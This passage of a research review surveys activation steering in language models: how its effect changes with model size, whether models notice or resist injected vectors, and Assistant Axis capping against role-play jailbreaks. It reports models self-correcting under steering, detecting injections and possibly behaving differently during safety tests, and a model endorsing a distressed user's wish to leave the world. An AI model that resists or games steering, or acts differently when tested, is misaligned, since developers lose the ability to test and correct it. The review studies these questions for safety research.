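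A steered model's choice between two printed answers also doesn't reliably predict what it writes. Raj generated free text using settings that had passed his multiple-choice and capability checks, and a judge model scored refusal from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average score from 2.62 to 2.25, as intended, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. Only sycophancy moved as intended both times, from 2.29 down to 1.35 and up to 2.77. The Llama 2 curve may therefore describe how models pick answers rather than how they respond to real requests.

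### Deliberate misbehaviour in OLMo 2

Developers need examples of bad answers to build classifiers that catch them, but well-trained models seldom produce any. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such examples by steering, and their experiments included a comparison of OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They steered towards sycophancy, hallucination, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a supplied text. For each behaviour, they extracted vectors from 128 pairs of examples by four methods, including the difference of averages with and without scaling to length 1. For each of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, they had both models answer 100 prompts at ten coefficients from 0.1 to 1.0.

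The researchers scored three properties of the text. A judge model rated how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, a reward model rated its coherence, and a lexical measure captured the variety of its vocabulary. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and combined the three in a harmonic mean:

utility = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

A harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25, so a model that writes incoherent text scores low even if it shows the behaviour strongly.

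On this measure, the correlation between model size and utility was negative in 14 of the 16 configurations. With only two sizes, this just means that the 7B model had the higher average in those 14. In the paired significance tests, which are more informative, the 7B model was significantly better in 8 configurations and the 32B model in 2, with no significant difference in the other 6. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 such tests, so the 7B model's lead is probably real under these settings, although the configurations share prompts and behaviours and are not independent. The 7B model also did better on success alone, so the penalties for incoherence and repetition don't explain its whole lead.

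Deshpande and colleagues' settings may have favoured the smaller model. They used the same ten raw coefficients for both models and steered every layer. This adds the vector more times in a deeper model, but each addition has less effect when the residual stream has a larger norm. One set of results suggests that the larger model was steered more weakly overall. For hallucination vectors of length 1, the correlation between the coefficient and coherence was −0.46 in the 7B model and −0.18 in the 32B. If the same coefficients disturb the larger model less, its coherence should respond less, and under-steering would explain some of its poor success. This is only a hint, because a correlation measures how consistently coherence fell, not how far.

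The effect of a coefficient also depends on how many layers are steered. When the 7B model was steered towards unfaithfulness to generate training data for a classifier, a coefficient of 0.7 at every layer worked about as well as a coefficient of 9 at layer 6 alone. Deshpande and colleagues caution against generalising their size result, which comes from two models in a single family.

### Steerable concepts in Pythia

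The evidence that points the other way comes from much smaller models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all base models with no training as chat assistants. He used 23 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia. For each concept, he made a steering vector in the usual way, by subtracting the average activations on prompts with the second answer from the average on prompts with the first. He added this vector to the model's activations on prompts where the first answer was wrong, and measured how much that answer's probability rose.

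Billa wanted to know in advance which concepts and layers would respond, and for this he used the logit lens, an existing technique. The logit lens applies a model's final conversion into word probabilities to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. For layer ℓ, his predictor is

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which this early conversion ranks the correct word first

The calculation needs no training and no steering. Billa calls a concept steerable if A exceeds 0.1 at any layer.

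| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts above the threshold, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average peak of A | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average rise in target probability from steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation between peak A and the rise | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The increase from 5 to 9 steerable concepts is in predicted steerability, since the count is based on the predictor's threshold. The third row shows the measured effect of steering, which does not increase steadily with model size. Billa describes it as growing about 3.4 times, which is true from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410M model already had a slightly larger effect than the 6.9B model, and all of the growth came from the first increase in size. The safest reading is that the smallest model is hard to steer on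 these concepts and that the other four show no clear trend.

The predictor also depends on whether the model answers the prompts correctly. At the best layer, A was between 0 and 0.17 on the prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly and between 0.47 and 0.95 on those it answered correctly. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so more of their concepts will pass the threshold even if steering works no better in those models.

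Still, the predictor helps with choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A was zero for all five of Billa's main groups of tasks up to layer 15, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect. For four of the five groups, steering at the layer with the highest A had at least 99.7% of the effect of steering at the best layer found by trying them all. The exception was geography, where A was highest at the final layer but steering there did almost nothing. Excluding the final layer from the search fixed this. Billa estimates that the predictor takes about a thirtieth of the compute of an exhaustive search for a 32-layer model, which would matter more in larger models.

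A trained classifier was a much worse guide to which layers to steer. It could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers changed nothing. Billa's explanation is that a concept can be present in the residual stream in a form that the model's output step can't use, so adding a vector changes the stream but not the answer.

Values of A from Qwen2.5-1.5B also predicted how concepts would rank by how well they steer in Qwen2.5-7B, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that researchers can screen concepts on a small model before running experiments on a larger one. Part of the correlation comes from concepts with an A near zero, which almost never steer and are found in every model. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, the correlation within a single model was 0.50 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B.

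All of this concerns single words. The predictor doesn't apply directly to persona vectors, because a trait like sycophancy has no one correct next word for the early conversion to find. In a small refusal test on Llama-3.2-1B, Billa replaced A with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, and that measure tracked the effect of steering across layers.

### Truthfulness in the original LLaMA models

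An older comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) steered the original 2023 LLaMA models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Their method adds vectors inside selected attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and steers more strongly when a classifier rates the current activations as less truthful.

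Steering alone did not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters. Larger models increasingly gave answers like "I have no comment", which count as truthful but give the user no information. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by putting example questions and answers in the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points steering then added to each score.

| Model | Gain in truthful answers | Gain in the combined truthful and informative score |
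|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 15.7 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 14.2 | 1.6 |

Steering worked better on the 65B model than on the 7B by the first score, but less than a quarter as well by the second. Both columns come from the same vectors, strengths and answers. The 33B model does not fit a steady decline in the second column.

### Gemma 3 and the narrowing usable range

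*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal post, gives the most pessimistic account of how model size affects steering. It argues that steering that is too weak fails because the model recovers and carries on as before, while steering that is too strong makes the output incoherent. If the usable range between them keeps shrinking as models improve, steering will eventually stop working at any strength.

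Let α₁ be the smallest coefficient that changes the behaviour and α₂ the largest that leaves the model's abilities mostly intact. Steering is usable only if α₁ is smaller than α₂, and the ratio α₂/α₁ measures the width of the usable range regardless of how the vector is scaled. A small model might have a range from 2 to 8 and a large one a range from 10 to 40. The large model needs coefficients five times as big, but both ratios are 4, so neither model is harder to control. If the large model's range ran from 10 to 12, the ratio would be 1.2, leaving almost no room for error. The Llama 2 and OLMo 2 results could reflect only a higher α₁, which would not show that the range narrows with size unless α₁ also rises proportionally faster than α₂.

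To test it, the post's author had Claude run a sweep on the Gemma 3 models, using a question about what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and steering was meant to make the models say "owl". The steering vector was the activations at "owl" minus those at "hawk" in a single pair of otherwise identical sentences. At each steering strength, the test recorded how often the response contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model got wrong.

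The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they gave the wrong answer and could still write code. The larger models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author tried two more questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, on the three smaller models, and the range again narrowed as model size increased.

Unlike the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 comparisons, this design sweeps the steering strength separately for each model, so differences in residual stream norm shouldn't create a false trend. However, a vector from one pair of sentences is noisy, and the first vector contrasted "owl" with "hawk" even though the model's own answer was "falcon". Scoring by the word "owl" also counts a response as a success when it says the caracara is not an owl. Three questions can't show whether the problem affects character traits, which don't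 compete with a firmly stored fact.

The author chose false facts as a stand-in for steering a model to believe that a test is real use. They were more cautious in the discussion below the post, where they suspected that larger models mostly have stronger and more redundant systems for recalling facts, spread over more layers, which one vector can't easily override. They also acknowledged that their own steering may have been poor, but the difference between the sizes still worried them.

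Billa's results are a reason to doubt that steering can never produce false answers. His method also pushes models towards wrong answers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it raised the probability of the wrong continent by 0.77. He used many prompts to build each vector, chose the best layer and measured only the next word, all of which make success easier. A model that gets the next word wrong may still correct itself a sentence later, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes does under steering.

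Several commenters objected that the test used the crudest available method. One suggested that larger models might organise their activations in more complex shapes, so that pushing them in a straight line soon produces activations unlike any the model normally has. If so, α₂ would fall while α₁ rises, but a method that follows the shape more closely could restore the range. The author replied that this would still be a worse position, because control would then depend on finding a better method for each new generation of models.

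Another commenter reported steering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters without a clear limit. That method uses the structure of the model's weights instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, and the claim comes from its developer. A third commenter wondered whether Google's safety training had made the open Gemma models resistant to steering while its internal models remained steerable. The author thought this unlikely, since Google releases Gemma partly for this kind of research.

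### Surveys across many families

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods are closely related to contrastive steering vectors, which they did not use. Both try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector that makes the model do the same task, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals. The first method adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the residual stream. The second takes the residual stream from a prompt with examples, called a task vector, and uses it to replace the residual stream of a prompt without them.

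Larger model size helped task vectors but not function vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, while results in smaller models were less stable. Results for function vectors showed almost no pattern across models, and Da Silva and colleagues could not explain them by the number of layers or attention heads, the width of the residual stream, or other features of the architecture. Further training for chat improved function vectors on average but weakened task vectors.

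With default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task had function vectors that recovered at least 90% of the accuracy five examples would give. Searching over the steering strength and the number of attention heads raised that share to 52%.

Raj's models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so his results can't show an effect of size, but they do show how much steerability varies among models of similar size. With capability loss limited to three percentage points, 8 of 14 settings held up on fresh questions in Mistral 7B and 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5 7B. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore show a substantial gap unrelated to scale.

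### Why the comparisons disagree

| Study | Models | Outcome | Strength | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 study | Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 70B | Choice between refusing and complying | One strength, not tuned by size | Weaker effect |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Success, coherence and diversity of free text | Same raw coefficients for both | Mostly worse |
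| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Probability of one word | Unscaled difference of averages | More concepts pass the predictor, no steady change in effect |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B to 65B | Truthful and informative answers | Adjusted to the activations | Similar or larger gain in truth, smaller combined gain at 65B |
| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3 | False answer without loss of coding ability | Swept for each model | Narrower range, then none |
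| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Concepts that pass controls | Tuned for each model | No clear trend |

Much of the conflict between these results comes from measuring different outcomes. Raising the probability of one word is easier than producing a few hundred words that show a behaviour and remain coherent and varied. Steering could work as well on a larger model as on a smaller one for the first task, but less well for the second. The LLaMA results show this pattern within a single experiment.

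Using fixed coefficients can create a trend in either direction. In the Qwen3 models, raw coefficients made larger models look easier to steer, and the trend vanished when Wu and colleagues corrected the scale. The Llama 2 and OLMo 2 comparisons may contain the opposite error, making larger models look harder to steer. Both downward trends from formal experiments on models above 7 billion parameters come from designs that did not tune the steering strength for each size. Among the pessimistic results, only the Gemma 3 sweep did so, but it is also the least rigorous of them.

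The behaviours differ as well. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse some requests, and they may train larger models more thoroughly. A stored fact competes with the model's other information about the subject. The Pythia models have had no chat training, so Billa's vectors did not act against a deliberately trained behaviour such as refusal. None of these comparisons separates the effect of parameter count from the effect of the training that accompanies it.

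The two results also come from different size ranges, since the largest Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters and the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion. Both results could be correct if steering improves up to about that size and declines beyond it. The Qwen3 comparison, which covers the middle of the combined range, gives this idea little support. After Wu and colleagues tuned the settings, the share of concepts that passed barely changed across their three largest models.

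For models above that size, the evidence that steering gets harder is suggestive at best, and the evidence that its usable range narrows is weaker. A fairer test would be to raise the steering coefficient on Llama 2 70B until its refusal rate moved as far as the 7B model's did, checking general abilities at each step. If the 70B model reached that point with its abilities intact, the published decline would be explained by a coefficient set too low for the larger model. If its output broke down first, the usable range would have narrowed.

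## Whether larger models notice and correct steering

A larger model could be hard to steer because it corrects itself partway through an answer, while the vector is still being added. The Gemma 3 sweep assumes that models recover in this way when steering is too weak. McKenzie and colleagues measured such recoveries in five models and found a clear effect only in the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers have tested whether models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations. A model can have this ability without being able to correct its answer.

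### Steering resistance in Llama-3.3-70B

McKenzie and colleagues asked each model 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or solve a quadratic equation. At every token the model generated, they added an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They chose features at random, after excluding the 100 most active in the model's normal answers to that question. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. They calibrated the strength separately for each feature, as described earlier.

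A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts and scored each attempt for how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. A new attempt began only where the steered model explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right". In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100, although the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

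The main measure combines two rates:

resistance rate = (share of answers with a restart) × (share of restarts that end with a higher score)

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts ended with a higher score, which gives a resistance rate of 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and had resistance rates below 1%. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused them. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, though from only 278 answers, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features.

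A success rate of one half is not impressive because, ignoring ties, the second attempt would score higher about half the time even if the two attempts were equally good on average. Resistance also depended on steering strength, peaking slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

### What triggers a restart

A model might restart because something in its activations registers the disturbance, or simply because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer, with steering switched off. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. With steering on, the same model restarted in only 2% to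 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of its corrections succeeded. (This is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and active steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. The "wait" in these answers is weak evidence that the model monitors its activations.

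The second control looked at what happens after a restart. Once the model has written a few sentences on the right subject, those sentences might keep it there without any further resistance. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes, using a separate relevance score:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No earlier on-topic text | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
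| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, as long as the post-restart text, raised the score by 21.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may give the model better context than an ordinary passage, or that restarting may trigger some internal mechanism.

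Selection may also explain part of the remainder. The study defines an episode of resistance as one in which the last attempt scored higher than the first. The third row therefore contains texts that had already succeeded, while the second row contains new continuations that were not filtered for success. A fairer comparison would include the failed restarts.

### Features and prompts that change the restart rate

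The researchers looked for an internal mechanism by searching for SAE features whose activity differed between correctly matched and randomly shuffled questions and answers, and found 26. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar activity left the resistance rate at 4.2%, a rise within the margin of error. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but three quarters of restarts happen without them.

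The 26 features don't reliably detect off-topic text, since only about half were more active when the text was off-topic. The check on 20 new questions is also weak. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 30% to 45% reduction in the resistance rate, but for the full set of features the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of roughly three answers.

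A prompt had a much larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and the resistance rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The increase was greater in larger models. The share of restarts that helped stayed about the same, so the prompt made the model try to correct itself more often but not more successfully. The prompt may only have made restart phrases more likely.

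Fine-tuning gave a similar result. After training on artificial examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. The model was not steered during this training, and training it while steered might have taught it something more useful.

### Detecting an injected vector in Claude

The best-known evidence on detection comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tested nine production models from the closed Claude family. The newest was Opus 4.1. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

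Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. For each of 50 words, he made a steering vector from the activations on a request to talk about that word, minus the average for other words. He added this vector throughout the answer. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported an injection before using the word. Requiring the report to come first excludes responses in which the model starts writing about bread, for example, and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

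Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" is an unlikely explanation.

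Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, and Lindsey suggests that detection may improve as models become more capable. Among the other Claude models, however, performance did not strongly correlate with capability. Detection also depended on the warning in the prompt, which ordinary steering experiments do not include. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector.

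### Replications on open-weight models

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
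| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, by layer | 0.7–12.9%, by layer | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, by layer | 1.3–13.9%, by layer | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% at strength 2, about 39% at strength 4 | 4.6% at strength 2 | 0% | Macar and colleagues |

The rates are not directly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald calculated theirs from coherent answers only, and they required just 5% of answers at each layer to be coherent. Still, the largest open model in the table did not have the highest detection rate, and a 27-billion-parameter model could also detect injections without false alarms.

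Some of the "yes" answers probably came from bias. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was about as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether another model had received an injection. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. At that layer, it reported injections into its own activations more often than it made these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe that some detection is real. When Qwen3 named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, which suggests that it could detect something unusual without identifying it.

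Within model families, detection of steering does not consistently rise or fall with size. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) found that the detection rate fell from 8.1% in Llama 3 8B to 1.7% in Llama 3 70B, but rose from 0.6% in Qwen2.5 7B to 7.9% in Qwen2.5 32B. They added the steering vector at only one token, which may explain why all four rates are so low.

The trend with model size is clearer on a different task. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, added a vector to one sentence in a list and asked the model which sentence it was. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters did no better than chance, while those with 3 and 8 billion scored about 65% and 88%. Three Gemma 4 models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest.

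This task may be too easy to be good evidence of introspection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations. Even in a network with random weights, it was right 37% of the time, where chance was 11%. An injected vector evidently leaves a trace in later tokens' activations even in an untrained model, so larger models may be better at using an obvious signal. Their injections were also extreme. At a relative strength of 4, compared with 0.20 in Raj's sweep of depths, the base version of OLMo 3 32B named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the vector entered at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it entered at layer 6.

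### How post-training changes detection

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. To find which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, false alarms still exceeded correct detections by 11.5 percentage points. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, correct detections exceeded false alarms by 9.8 points, and false alarms were close to zero. When the researchers repeated DPO with the preferences reversed, false alarms exceeded correct detections by 21.8 points.

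In Gemma, a group of features in later layers promotes the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates many weak features in the layers just after the injection point, and together these suppress the later group. The base model showed this pattern only weakly.

Other parts of post-training can hide detection. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues think that models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this also suppresses accurate reports. A small trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. Prompts can also raise detection. Macar and colleagues cite *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that detection rose from 0.3%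 to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about introspection.

A closed model's low detection rate could reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself. Lederman and Mahowald found direct signs of a gap between what models detect and what they report. In trials where the two large models answered "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection.

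### Detection without resistance

Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to detect steering, then checked whether detection helped them resist it. The best detector, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts with no false alarms. But when the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often than they had before training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

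Part of the increase occurred because strong steering often reduced the original models to gibberish, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The fine-tuning also weakened safety training. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests afterward, up from 1%. These side effects make it hard to say whether detection itself makes models easier to steer, but detection clearly did not protect them.

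The trained detectors were also narrow. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was at least 64% for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but below 10% for vectors from methods that produced quite different directions.

### Whether frontier models would resist steering

The case that frontier models resist steering more rests on one 70B model, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of its size from those of its architecture and training. The only comparison within the Llama family is also confounded because Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 are different releases, and the researchers steered the larger model at an earlier relative depth. This left 47 later layers to process the disturbance, compared with 13 in the smaller model, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that earlier steering leaves more room for correction. In the Gemma 2 family, resistance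 stayed below 1% even at 27 billion parameters and at the more favourable of two layers.

A rate of 3.8% is also too low to explain why larger models looked harder to steer in other experiments. In the Llama 2 study, the fitted drop was more than three times as large, and the two-choice format didn't allow models to restart their answers.

The true rate of recovery could be higher than measured, because the judge counted only explicit corrections. If a model drifted back to the question without comment, the judge counted this as a single attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that this judge had rated 8 or more. The size of any silent recovery therefore remains unknown.

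Models trained to reason at length might restart more often than Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training. Reasoning models already commonly correct themselves explicitly, and the prefilling test suggests that off-topic text is enough to trigger this. If so, frontier models could resist steering more because of their training, even if size has no effect. No experiment has tested this under steering.

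Persona vectors may provoke less of this behaviour. A sycophantic answer to a question about a business plan is still about the business plan, so it lacks the obvious change of subject that seems to trigger restarts. The 3.8% figure is also weak evidence about character traits, because the tests excluded abstract features. McKenzie and colleagues leave safety-relevant steering to future work. However, Lindsey's results give some reason for caution, since Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal.

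If a model detects steering during a safety test, it could behave differently as a result, even if it doesn't resist the steering. The test would then measure that reaction as well as the behaviour the developer wanted to study.

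## Steering experiments on the largest open-weight models

The largest open-weight models are far larger than those used in most steering research. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 at 1.04 trillion. The more detailed steering experiments on large models have used models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Several used Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues tested for steering resistance.

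### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) adapted the persona-vector method from single traits to whole characters. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest models their computing budget allowed.

The researchers started with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. For each role, they averaged the residual stream at the middle layer separately over the full and partial role-play answers, using only groups with at least ten answers. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

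They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which a set of vectors varies, ranked by how much the vectors vary along each. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The roles' positions along it were closely correlated, above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agreed less on the other directions. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

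The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, fell close to one end of the main direction. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a simple difference of averages:

v = (average of h over ordinary answers) − (average of the full role-play vectors)

At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction, where 1 means that the two point the same way. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for other models because the main direction may not separate the Assistant from other characters in every model.

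This is good evidence that the method works across model families at 27 to 70 billion parameters, though the effects of steering were less uniform. Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models adopt other identities more often, but Qwen tended to invent a human life story, Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters, and Llama did each about equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma drifted into mystical, poetic prose.

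Steering the models towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a character. The reduction came mostly from the models redirecting the conversation to something harmless, and outright refusals rose only slightly.

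Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. The researchers extracted the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. When completing a sentence that began "My job is to", the steered base models described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious or spiritual purposes less often.

### Activation capping

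A constant push towards the Assistant affects every answer, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues' alternative, activation capping, intervenes only when the residual stream moves too far from the Assistant end:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the residual stream onto it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed, so "capping" here means enforcing a floor. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. The coefficient therefore varies from token to token.

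The researchers chose τ by testing four percentiles of the projections from their role-play and ordinary answers. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is close to the average projection for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping also slightly shifts some of them.

Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. McKenzie and colleagues steered the same Llama model at layer 33. Different interventions have therefore worked in one model at depths from about 41% to 89%, so it is hard to name one best layer for the model.

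With these settings, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the unsteered rates were within the range above, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still have succeeded.

The result is probably somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds, then reported the best combination's results on the same jailbreaks and capability tests they had used to choose it. Some of its advantage could be luck that wouldn't carry over to new prompts. They also chose it by the sum of the percentage changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

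Capping may be more useful for conversations that go wrong without a deliberate attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This evidence comes from individual examples, and the simulated user couldn't react to the improved answers.

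All three models use every weight for every token. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so none ran as a reasoning model, and they state that none is a frontier model.

### Dose and response in Llama-3.3-70B

*From Behavior to Mechanism* compares six frontier language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its "steering" of these six consists of prompts that put pressure on the model. The study changes activations in only one, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 40 of 80.

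The experiment studied a narrow behaviour, asking a clarifying question when a prompt requests a slightly inappropriate tone, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Without any pressure, Llama asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of 100 such prompts and answered most of the others directly. The steering vector is the average activation just before the clarifying questions minus the average just before the other responses, scaled to length 1. The researcher built it from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

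| Coefficient | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate relative strength | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The relative strengths are calculated from the median length of the residual stream at layer 40, which was 12.1. At both extremes, the added vector was about as long as the residual stream, which is about five times the relative strength Raj used in his sweep of depths. The study describes the text as fluent and on-task even at these strengths, but it did not measure coherence or capability.

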